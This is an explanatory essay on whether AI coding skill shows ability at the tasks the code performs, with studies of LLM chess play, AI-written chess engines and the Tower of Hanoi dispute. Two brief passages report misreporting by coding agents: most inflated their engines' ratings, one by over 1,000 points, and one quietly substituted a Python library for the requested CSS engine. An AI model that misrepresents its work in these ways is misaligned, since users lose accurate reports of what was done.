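# Does Writing a Program for a Task Show the Ability to Do It? Coding Skill, Narrow Competence and Claims of AGI

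## From writing a program to doing the task: the inference and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. People disagree about whether skill at programming is evidence that such a system exists. AI systems now write programs well, and programs do many things that people once did in their heads, from keeping accounts to playing chess. On one view, a system that writes a chess program can therefore play chess, and a system that can write a program for almost anything is general. Critics answer that the author of a chess program may play chess poorly, and that someone who has written a thousand such programs has shown one skill, programming. The disagreement is partly about measurements and partly about the word "can", which covers several different situations.

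### Basic terms

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. Developers make one by training a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings, to continue text; they then train it further to answer questions, reason and act. A language model produces text, which may be a program, but it cannot run that program on its own. A coding agent is a language model that can write code, run it, read the result and try again without a person in between. It can do this because of the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness passes the code to a computer, returns the output to the model, keeps notes and gives the model access to other tools. In the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the combination as "LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model.

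A coding agent's success may therefore belong to the model or to the whole assembly. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of language models that failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, until developers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The models then played reasonably well, though they themselves had not changed, so anyone reporting the result has to specify whether they are describing the model or the assembly.

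The word "general" in AGI marks a contrast with narrow systems, which do one kind of task, however well, and which nobody can turn to another task without rebuilding them. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts, among computer scientists who thought that projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue had drawn the field away from broadly capable machines. Present definitions fall into three families:

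- Breadth of ability: a system is general if it performs at some stated human level over a wide range of tasks, as in the graded levels that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023.
- Efficiency of learning: a system is general to the extent that it picks up unfamiliar skills from little experience, an approach associated with the researcher François Chollet.
- Economic value: the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

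The choice of AGI definition affects the argument from programming. On an economic definition, it hardly matters whether a system produces something directly or through a program, because an employer who pays for the finished product has little reason to care. The route also matters little on the DeepMind levels, which deliberately classify systems by what they can do and not by how they do it. If AGI is defined by how efficiently a system learns, a large library of finished programs counts for less, because the library may hold what other people learned slowly.

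### The inference in two steps

The argument has this form:

1. A system writes a program. The program does task T. So the system can do T.
2. Programs exist for most mental tasks. The system can write them. So the system is general.

In the premises of step 1, the system writes the program, and the program, run on a computer, does T. The conclusion then credits the system with doing T. People accept this inference in some conversations and reject it in others. They say that a bank can clear a million payments overnight, knowing that its computers do the work. An engineer who designs a forklift can get a pallet onto a high shelf, but nobody infers that the engineer is strong. Whether the inference is acceptable depends on what the speaker wants to know, such as whether the pallet will reach the shelf or how much the engineer can lift.

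The reverse inference, from doing a task to being able to program it, also fails. Almost everyone can recognise a friend's face, but very few of them could write a program that does it. Doing a task and programming it are separate abilities, so evidence for one is at best indirect evidence for the other.

Step 2 repeats the weakness of step 1 for every task it covers, and it adds two premises. The first is that programs exist for most mental tasks, many of which nobody has programmed. The second is that the system can write these programs, but the evidence for this always comes from a sample. Having a program for each task on a list also doesn't show that the system can handle new tasks, because it might write a correct program for every task a person has first described to it precisely and still fail at one that nobody has described.

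### Four situations, with one multiplication

Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers by the method taught in schools requires 144 single-digit products, many carries, and the addition of twelve rows. The answer has 23 or 24 digits.

A language model may do this directly, producing the digits of the answer itself without running a program. Its accuracy depends heavily on the model and on how much room it has for working. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, none larger than a three-digit by a four-digit number, and allowed at most ten tokens (short pieces of text) for each answer, which leaves no space for intermediate steps. The models got between 25% and 61% right, and one got 0.8% of the largest problems right. The wrong answers were often close, with an average error of 1.1% for one model, so something in the network tracks the rough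 size of the product even when the digits are wrong.

The strongest language models, however, can now do long multiplication. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gave ten models problems that included products of numbers from 2 to 20 digits long, with a budget of 32,768 tokens per answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, and twelve digits is well within this range. All their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

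Suppose instead that the model writes a program and a person runs it. In Python, the program can be a single line with an asterisk between the two numbers. The person sees the product on the screen, even if the model never had it in any form. The line is also very little evidence that the model knows how to multiply, because the model only needs to know that the asterisk means "multiply"; the people who built Python supplied the method. The model could get the same answer by writing a longer program that goes through the digits, carries and adds up the rows, and that program would be evidence that it knows the procedure.

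A coding agent writes the program, then also runs it, reads the 24 digits and uses them, perhaps in the next line of an engineering calculation. For the purposes of the person who asked, the agent has the answer. It can still make mistakes outside the arithmetic, such as miscopying a digit from the question, choosing the wrong operation or putting the result in the wrong place. It can catch some of these errors by running a check, which a model that hands over its code and receives nothing back cannot do.

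Finally, a system may receive a program that other people wrote. A model can use a calculator without any account of how it works, but it has to recognize when a calculation is needed and state it correctly, and neither is trivial. *Sketchpad* describes a small model that does schoolbook arithmetic one step at a time on a sheet, with three cells visible at once. Mohsenvand supplied the layout and procedures, trained the model on all 2,446 possible steps, and proved that if every step is right and the surrounding software works correctly, the answer is right for problems of any length. Without the special training, the model got 12 of the 2,446 steps right. A conversational version also had to choose when to use the sheet. Given four examples but no training for this, it used the sheet in about 81% of the cases that needed it, and after training in about 99%. With the arithmetic guaranteed,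 the remaining difficulty was turning word problems into computations, which the trained model did correctly for only 92.8% of them.

*Sketchpad* also shows that the boundaries between the situations are not perfectly sharp. The network computes every digit, which looks like direct performance, but it follows a procedure it did not devise, and ordinary code moves it along the sheet. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment that van Duijn and colleagues retell, has a similar arrangement. A person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for handling Chinese symbols and passes out fluent answers. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rule does not amount to understanding them. For the present question, it matters more that someone else wrote the rule book. A large share of any skill at Chinese conversation shown in the answers belongs to that writer.

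Multiplication suits the argument from programming unusually well because anyone can check the answer by dividing the product by one of the numbers and seeing whether the result is the other. Comforting a child who has woken from a nightmare is different, because no one can write down what counts as success. Silence is not a reliable test, since a frightened child may also go quiet, and what helps depends on the child, the night and the person who comes into the room. A programmer can write a program that prints soothing sentences but has no way to tell a good program of this kind from a bad one, so nothing supports the premise "the program does task T".

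Developers can partly get around this by collecting examples of comforting, asking people to rate them, and training a network on the ratings. The trained network is itself a program, although nobody wrote out its rules. But somebody still has to judge whether the ratings are a fair substitute for success. Step 1 is most secure for tasks that have a written test of success. Step 2 covers most mental tasks, and nobody has shown that most of them have such a test.

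### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers debated a claim similar to step 1 long before machines wrote code. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) attacked the view that skill consists in knowing truths. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the maxims would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something never reduces to knowing facts. He added that someone who has mastered the general truths of cooking or driving might teach them well yet cook or drive badly, while a gifted cook might never have considered them.

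Language models show something similar. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2025 finding by Mancoridis and others, called "Potemkin understanding". Models correctly defined a concept, such as an alternating rhyme scheme, but then made mistakes in applying it that no human who could define it would make.

A program, however, differs from a list of maxims. A maxim such as "control the centre" needs a reader with some sense of chess, whereas a working chess program needs only a computer, because its author has spelled out every step and left nothing to judgement. The program's author has thus solved the problem that defeats Ryle's stupid player, who knows the maxims but cannot apply them. But the machine applies the instructions, and an author who plays without it is again like someone who only knows maxims. Ryle's remarks on skills that are hard to spell out in this way apply to the case of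 the frightened child. He wrote that experts in disciplines like tactics and literary style "can only show what they know", by exercising it.

In the best-known reply to Ryle, *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Their account, quoted in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak 2008), uses the example of a girl named Hannah. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows of some way *w* that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she thinks of this fact "under a practical mode of presentation".

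Much depends on that final condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates why with a learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and correctly says that the learner could swim that way too. The learner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson's defenders answer that the learner does not yet hold the proposition in a practical form, and their critics object that "practical form" presupposes the skill it should explain. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to computer programs, which break a task down into the smallest operations that a given system can execute. On Pavese's account, people represent a task practically when they represent it through instructions they are able to carry out, and anyone who does so has the ability to perform the task.

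On Pavese's account, whether a program counts as practical knowledge depends on which system can execute its operations. A Python program for long multiplication consists of operations that a Python interpreter, the software that runs such programs, can execute. The program is therefore practical knowledge for the model and the interpreter taken together. For the model alone, it may be no more than a correct description, unless the model can also carry out the same steps in its own text. Ryle would have reached much the same conclusion by different reasoning.

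The difference is easy to miss in English because "knows how to play the piano" can mean knowing how one could play it or knowing how to play it oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* separates the two meanings. Stanley and Williamson mention a ski instructor who knows how to do a stunt that she is unable to perform. Their opponents reply that she knows how a skier in general does it, which is different from knowing how to do it herself. A program's author is often in the instructor's position. Writing the program shows knowledge of how the task can be done, but doesn't show whether the author can do it.

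### Having an ability and being able to acquire it

The swimming case has a further ambiguity. Stanley later suggested that "you could swim like that" may mean that the learner could do so in her present state, or that she could do so after training. The claim that a model could do a task is ambiguous in the same way if the model has never written a program for the task but would write one if asked. Writing the program corresponds to the learner's training, though it might take only a few seconds.

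It is partly a matter of convention whether a system counts as having an ability that it can acquire in seconds. A broad definition of AGI includes abilities a system can learn as well as those it already has. But learning a skill and writing a program leave the new ability in different places. Swimming lessons change the swimmer, who can then use the skill in any water. When a model writes a program, its settings stay the same and the new ability is stored in a file, so if someone deletes the file, the model has to write the program again.

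The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability, because she has no racquet and no ball. A coding agent without its interpreter is in a similar position, but the comparison somewhat overstates the agent's ability, because the interpreter does all of the multiplying, while a racquet does none of the player's judging or timing.

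The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities fits better. A narrow ability depends only on a thing's internal make-up, so two exact duplicates must share it, while a wide ability also depends on the surroundings. ("Narrow" in this sense is unrelated to narrow systems.) A model that multiplies in its own text shows a narrow ability, and one that multiplies through Python shows a wide one. Wide abilities are not inferior. People do most of their serious arithmetic with pencils or machines, and Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's memory, in a passage that van Duijn and colleagues apply to agents. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the interpreter is arguably part of the agent. If so, the agent can multiply, but this doesn't show whether the model inside it can.

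### Competence and performance

Test scores are hard to interpret because competence differs from performance, a distinction cognitive scientists take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) proposes a version for machines. It defines performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it by panicking. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites a complaint by Harding and Sharadin that evaluations of AI systems often blur the distinction, treating good scores as proof of competence and bad scores as proof of its absence.

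Limited working space can hide competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the analogy of a student who fails to solve a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. The small models that had ten tokens for each product were like the student without paper, so their low scores measure mental arithmetic and may understate what they could do with more tokens.

Whether a program makes a test fairer or defeats its purpose depends on the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf report a dispute over letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Language models did well on these. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the scores fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without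 a Python interpreter, so the failure was in counting. A small counting program makes the puzzles a fairer test of analogy, but in a test of counting it would do what the examiner wanted to see the model do.

An unfamiliar method does not count against competence either. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a giant table of memorised sums would amount to competence at addition, since it fails on any sum outside the table, but they accept any method that works in general, however unlike a human's. A correct multiplication program meets that standard, though it is competent only at multiplication. The dispute is over how much of that competence to credit to the system that wrote the program.

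### Three questions for each case

The cases that follow differ in what the system produced, who ran it and what the examiners counted. Three questions make them comparable.

- Did the system find the procedure itself? A person may have supplied it, or the model may have met it many times in its training text, as any model has met long multiplication. Working out a procedure for an unfamiliar task is stronger evidence than reproducing a well-known one.
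- Did it run the program and use the result itself? If a person ran the code and acted on the output, the system has shown that it can program the task. If the system did all of this, the model and its harness together have done the task, and a separate test has to establish what the model can do alone.
- Does the same system manage a new task without a redesign? A harness that engineers have built around one game or one kind of puzzle may succeed there and be useless elsewhere. What counts towards generality is the range of tasks that one system handles as it stands, including tasks its builders did not have in mind.

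## Checkers and chess: programs that outplay their authors

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, was an unremarkable checkers player who wrote a program that learned to beat him. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes the program in enough detail to separate what Samuel contributed from what the machine did. To choose a move, the program:

1. listed its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on for several moves ahead;
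2. scored each position at the end of these lines by measuring features such as mobility and control of the centre, multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results;
3. worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program;
4. played the move that came out best on that assumption.

Samuel gave the program two ways to improve. First, it stored positions with the scores it had worked out by looking ahead. If a later search ended at a stored position, that score already took further moves into account, so the program in effect searched deeper. Second, it adjusted its weights. It compared the score it gave a position directly with the score it got by looking ahead from there, and changed the weights to reduce the difference. One copy, Alpha, did this while playing against another copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during the game.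 When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights.

Samuel supplied the rules, the search method and a list of 38 features. The program learned which features mattered and how much weight to give each, and by his account it became a better player than he was after only eight to ten hours of play. Samuel understood every step and could have carried out any one of them with a pencil, but he could not search thousands of positions for each move, and he did not know the right weights in advance. In 1966, however, the program lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, two of the world's best players.

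### Deep Blue and what people expected of chess

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997, also searched ahead and scored positions, but on a much larger scale. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed a chip that generated chess moves and scored positions on about 8,000 features. A computer with 30 processors directed 480 of these chips, and together they searched up to about 200 million positions a second. In the opening, the machine used some 4,000 positions that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin and others had prepared, and in endings with very few pieces it looked up the correct result in a table.

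None of Deep Blue's three principal builders, Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, was near grandmaster strength, although Campbell was a strong amateur. Knowing how Deep Blue chose its moves did not let them choose such moves themselves. At 200 million positions a second, it could examine 36 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than 1,100 years to examine as many. Alan Turing did once run a chess program by hand, in 1952, taking around half an hour over each move, and lost to a colleague.

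Many researchers had expected strong chess to require much more than fast search. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess has far too many possible continuations to examine them all, and good human players examine very few, so a good program seemed also to need judgement about which moves deserved attention. Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), predicting that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought that programs able to do that would have general intelligence, and might answer an invitation to play by saying they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

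Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers or discuss poetry, so its win refuted the claim that playing chess at the highest level requires general intelligence. That claim was based on observations of people, who have no specialized hardware for chess and must play with the same memory and attention they use for everything else. Even among people the link is modest. Burgoyne and colleagues' 2016 review of many studies found a correlation of about 0.24 between chess skill and several measures of cognitive ability. Hofstadter changed his mind in 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue took a game from Kasparov. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the *New York Times*.

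Deep Blue's success shows that a program can play chess well without general intelligence, but it leaves open whether writing such a program requires it. Newell, Shaw and Simon were writing about what it would take to devise a chess machine, and the people who devised Deep Blue did have general intelligence. This gap in the refutation matters for programs that write other programs.

The term AGI dates from the year of the match, when the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on military technology. A few years later the researcher Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title, and the term spread among researchers frustrated with single-task systems like Deep Blue.

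### How well language models play

Unlike Deep Blue, language models can discuss poetry, but until recently most of them played chess very badly.

Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players into an expected score. A player rated R who meets an opponent rated S can expect an average of

1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

points per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Each pool of players has its own scale. The website chess.com, the international federation FIDE and the volunteers who rate chess programs all use Elo, but 1,800 in one pool may not equal 1,800 in another.

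In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models. For each move, the software opened a new conversation in which the model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. The model did not see earlier moves. It lost if it gave three invalid answers in a row or used up ten turns without moving. In the first stage, each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked moves at random.

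Most models could not reliably beat this opponent. Models without reasoning training delivered checkmate in only 0.7% of games on average, and 71.9% of their games ended because they broke the format or kept choosing invalid moves. Reasoning models delivered checkmate in 45.4% of games on average, and 24.4% of their games ended because of such errors. Qwen2.5-Max, one of the best models without reasoning training, could make legal moves but could not checkmate an opponent that had no plan. It drew 29 of its 30 games, which ran on average almost to the length limit. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won every game.

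In the second stage, the best models played Dragon 1, a chess program with adjustable strength. The strongest model that Kolasani and colleagues rated this way, o3 at low effort, reached a rating of about 758 on the chess.com scale, where the average user is rated 611 and the top player, Magnus Carlsen, 2839. It scored 3% against Dragon at a setting of roughly 1375.

The form of the prompt changed the results a lot. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3% against the random player in the standard set-up. It scored 95.0% when the software described the board in FEN, a one-line notation that chess programs use, and 96.7% when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to pick one. With 30 games per setting, a difference of a few points could be chance, but these gaps of more than 20 points are too large for that. Since the chess was the same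 each time, some of the weakness in the standard set-up came from handling the interface.

Without the list of legal moves, but with the board still in FEN, o4-mini dropped from 95.0% to 86.7%, while xAI's Grok 3 Mini dropped much further, from 63.3% to 36.7%. Kolasani and colleagues also compared the models' chess ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. The correlation was 0.69, but so few models had both scores that it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

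Newer models play better. *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis dated July 2026, uses figures from a benchmark website of the same name. The analysis is on a York University web server but is signed "Claude.ai", so a chatbot apparently wrote it, not York researchers. The highest rating it lists is 1149, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, followed by 1119 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 is rated 1029. The leading entries include no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model, so today's best models may well be stronger.

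The analysis attributes the models' weak play to a single cause, losing track of the board. Its main evidence is that a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when the software supplied a list of legal moves. This shows that the model had trouble working out which moves were legal, but not that it chose better moves once it had the list, since a player picking from the list at random would make a legal move every time. The model still made illegal moves 27% of the time with the list in front of it, so it has some problem besides tracking the board.

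The ratings also follow the illegal moves less closely than the diagnosis implies. The website's coherence score is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 has the highest score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores only 0.810, yet its rating is 120 points higher. Losing track of the board is clearly part of the problem, but the models also differ in how well they choose among legal moves.

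### The engines that models write

Chess programs, usually called engines, still have the parts that Samuel's checkers program had: a routine that lists legal moves, a search and a way to score positions. Coding agents can now write all of them. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026), two agents produced 34 engines in 17 languages. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Codex, running OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4. Acher asked for an engine in a given language, installed missing tools, reported errors and sometimes told the agent to make the engine stronger, but he did not suggest chess ideas or algorithms.

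Acher and Jézéquel then had the engines play opponents of known strength under fixed conditions. The best, a Java engine by Claude Code, reached a rating of 2096, give or take 132, which they describe as the level of a solid club player or weak expert. It took three prompts and cost about two dollars at the uniform price they used to compare engines. A Rust engine reached 1989, and mid-range engines scored between 1400 and 1700. Some engines were very weak, including one in SQL, a database query language, at about 520 and one in APL at about 690.

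Most of the agents tested their engines without being asked, but usually with too few games and too little time per move. Most overestimated their engine's rating by 200 points or more, and one claimed 2481 for an engine measured at 1403.

More direction and more computing can produce far better results. *Sable 1.6* (Hogarth, 2026) describes a chess engine that Claude wrote in about a week under Hogarth's direction. Its scoring function is a small neural network, which Hogarth trained on his home computer, over four rounds, using games the engine played against itself. From 640 test games against engines with known ratings, he estimated its strength at about 3200 on the scale of CCRL, a group that rates engines. Engines at that level are far stronger than any human player. Hogarth supplied goals such as "make it faster", ran the training and decided which changes to keep. He says most of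 the chess-programming knowledge came from the model.

Chess Engines Diary's *New Chess Engine Testing Policy (Starting Jan 1, 2026)* (2025) complained of a flood of AI-written engines. It reported building a basic one in under three minutes, but called such quick engines primitive and weak. Others are strong enough for TCEC, the leading competition between engines. According to Chessdom's *The LLMs revolution has arrived in chess?*, TCEC's organisers were preparing a rule on AI-written engines just before its 30th edition.

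| Player | What chooses the moves | Rating | Source of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | the model | about 758 | Kolasani and colleagues, chess.com scale |
| GPT-5.4 | the model | 1029 | *ChessBench* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | the model | 1149 | *ChessBench* |
| SQL engine by Claude Code | the program | 523 ± 297 | Acher and Jézéquel |
| C++ engine by Codex | the program | 1709 ± 111 | Acher and Jézéquel |
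| Java engine by Claude Code | the program | 2096 ± 132 | Acher and Jézéquel |
| Sable 1.6 | the program | about 3200 | Hogarth's estimate, CCRL scale |

The scales differ, so small gaps in this table mean little, but the gap between the best direct play and the best engines is large. If 1149 and 2096 were on the same scale, the weaker player could expect less than half a point from a hundred games. But the table compares different models from different studies. A better comparison would be between one model's moves and the play of code that the same model wrote.

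### One model, playing directly and through code

Google DeepMind researchers made this comparison in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules in ordinary language and records of some games. The model wrote the rules as a Python program that listed the legal moves, worked out the position after each move and recognised the end of the game. The researchers checked the program against the recorded games and sent errors back to the model to fix. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard search method, then used the program to play out many possible continuations and pick the move that did best. For games with hidden cards or pieces, the model also wrote code to guess what the player could not see.

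The researchers tested this on ten games, including four they invented so that the games could not have appeared in the model's training data. In nine of the ten, the system did as well as or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The model wrote the rules, but the researchers supplied the search method. A program that only encodes the rules of chess does not play chess, so much of the stronger play is due to the search method and the computer running it.

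Another Google DeepMind team tackled illegal moves in *AutoHarness* (2026). In a chess contest on Kaggle, such moves had caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team had Flash write programs to check its own moves, and let it revise the code when the game rejected a move. The finished programs blocked every illegal move in 145 text-based games, and with their help Flash did better than Pro.

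This result is evidence against the idea that the model does not know the rules. It could write them accurately enough for a computer to enforce, yet it broke them when it played. The model resembles Ryle's pupil, who could recite every maxim and still played badly, except that it did not write the rules from memory alone. It used the game's rejections to find errors in its code.

The team then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a complete player in code, which chose every move without consulting the model. On 16 one-player games, these programs earned a higher average reward than two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, earned by playing directly.

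### Who has the skill?

One way to describe such results is that the author lacks the skill but owns a tool that has it. The other is that the author and the program have the skill together, so asking how well the author plays alone makes no more sense than asking how well a violinist plays without a violin.

Removing a tool from a system shows how much the system's skill depends on it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) describes Queen, a model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026. A network from an existing open-source engine processes the position, and a small language model turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. Queen is rated 2697, lower than the network alone at 2987. Without the network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. In this case the chess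 skill plainly came from the network, and the language model added explanations.

Queen's language model did not write that network, whereas a coding agent that loses its chess engine can write another. That is a real difference in the ability to acquire a chess player, but it doesn't change how well the agent itself plays.

Describing the author and program as a team fits best when the author contributes during play. In a 2005 tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers against teams that included grandmasters. They influenced the moves by deciding which program to trust and which lines it should examine more deeply. Gemini 2.5 Flash and its rule checker were also a team, because the model proposed moves and the program rejected the illegal ones. Once the model had written a complete player, it contributed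 nothing more to any game.

Deep Blue's builders were somewhere in between. They adjusted the machine between games, but during play one of them only moved the pieces. They also didn't necessarily understand its moves. Late in the first game of the 1997 match, the machine made a puzzling rook move that Kasparov's camp took as a sign of very deep calculation. Campbell later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had caused it.

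The joint description also applies too easily. Anyone can download Stockfish, the strongest open-source engine, onto a phone, and the person and phone together can then beat the world champion. If this counts as being able to play chess, almost everybody can play at that level, and we learn nothing about a person by saying so. An author differs from an owner in having made the program. In 1997 Hsu, Campbell and Hoane received the $100,000 Fredkin Prize for building a machine that could beat the world champion, not for their own skill at chess.

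The tool description is therefore more accurate for engines that run by themselves. The program has the skill at chess, while its author is skilled at making chess programs. The program's strength also depends on how fast it runs, not only on the author's design. Acher and Jézéquel had Codex translate their best Java engine into Rust and COBOL. The Rust version reached a rating of 1922, but the COBOL version reached only 1404 with the same design, because COBOL runs such a search far more slowly.

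### Recalling published engines

How much an engine shows about its author's ability depends on how the author developed it. Stockfish and many smaller engines are open source, and the Chess Programming Wiki explains the standard techniques in detail. A model that has read this code and documentation may need very little of the ingenuity that Samuel and Hsu needed to write an engine.

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, distinguish three ways in which a model might produce code for a known algorithm. It may recite text from its training almost word for word. It may retrieve an algorithm it knows, rebuilding it from memory, perhaps in a new form. Or it may synthesise a solution it has not met in that form by working it out from the problem. The researchers tested 15 mostly small models on 77 well-known algorithms, and the programs passed only 41.2% of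 the time. Presenting the same graph problem in a different format could lower a model's score by more than ten percentage points. Much larger models write the engines discussed here, but the results show that even retrieval can fail.

Acher and Jézéquel checked 29 of their engines for copying by searching for borrowed chess libraries, distinctive constants from well-known engines, and signs in the records that the agents were adapting someone else's code. They judged 27 to be written from scratch. Of the other two, one was a Rust engine that took its board and legal moves from an existing library. The other was supposed to be in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but in early drafts the agent quietly used a Python chess library for the chess and CSS only to draw the board. Several more engines were in languages, such as the typesetting language TeX, for which Acher and Jézéquel could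 find no comparable earlier engine that the agents could have copied.

They did find signs of a common source. Of the 26 engines where they could isolate one part of the search, 19 used the wiki's term for a step, "stand pat". Eleven contained a cut-off value of 900 to 950, which matches the wiki's article. But the engines shared little text, and none reproduced the piece values of the wiki or of Sunfish, a popular small engine. Maveli and colleagues would call this retrieval. The agents knew the published method and could rebuild it in whatever language they were given.

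Recall does not explain everything, since models were also trained on many good chess games. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Models still do not play like those players, even though they can use published descriptions of engines to write engines that play better than many of them. The most likely reason is that a model writing an engine has to get the method right only once, after which a computer applies it exactly, millions of times, while a model playing directly has to get every move right itself.

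Some of Sable's strength also did not come from published text. Its network got its weights from the engine's own games, much as Samuel's program did, although the training technique was already well known. In *Code World Models*, the four invented games had no published programs. The model still wrote usable code for their rules, but it was given those rules in words and did not have to devise a way of playing well.

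StarCraft is a harder test of that. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave recent models one hour each to write a program that plays this fast strategy game, in which each player sees only part of the map. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs, though an hour is a short time for such a task. The models did better the more they used the hour for practice games against strong opponents.

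## The Tower of Hanoi dispute of 2025

Chess has no short procedure that guarantees good play, which explains why someone can write a chess engine that plays better than they do. The Tower of Hanoi, a nineteenth-century disk puzzle, by contrast has a complete solution that fits in a few lines. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that leading language models failed at the puzzle once it had about eight disks, even when given the solution method. Critics replied that the same models could write a program that solves it for any number of disks.

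### The puzzle and its solution

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest disk can go to the third peg, the player has to clear the other disks onto the spare peg, and afterwards has to bring them back on top of it. Each of these two jobs is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so a program can solve it by calling itself:

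```
def solve(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print("Move disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
        solve(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

No method takes fewer moves. M(n) is the smallest number of moves that n disks need. The largest disk cannot move until all the others sit together on one peg, which takes at least M(n − 1) moves. It then moves at least once, and the others need at least M(n − 1) more moves to rejoin it. So M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk needs one move, the values are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^n − 1. Eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023, fifteen need 32,767 and twenty need 1,048,575. The list of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, while the program that prints it stays five lines long.

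### What Apple's researchers measured

The dispute began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. The paper compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model produced 25 answers at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The models had no tools, so the experiment measured direct performance. A simulator checked the moves in order, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a solution did not have to be the shortest.

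The models faced three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers at opposite ends of a line must swap places by sliding or jumping, without ever moving backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

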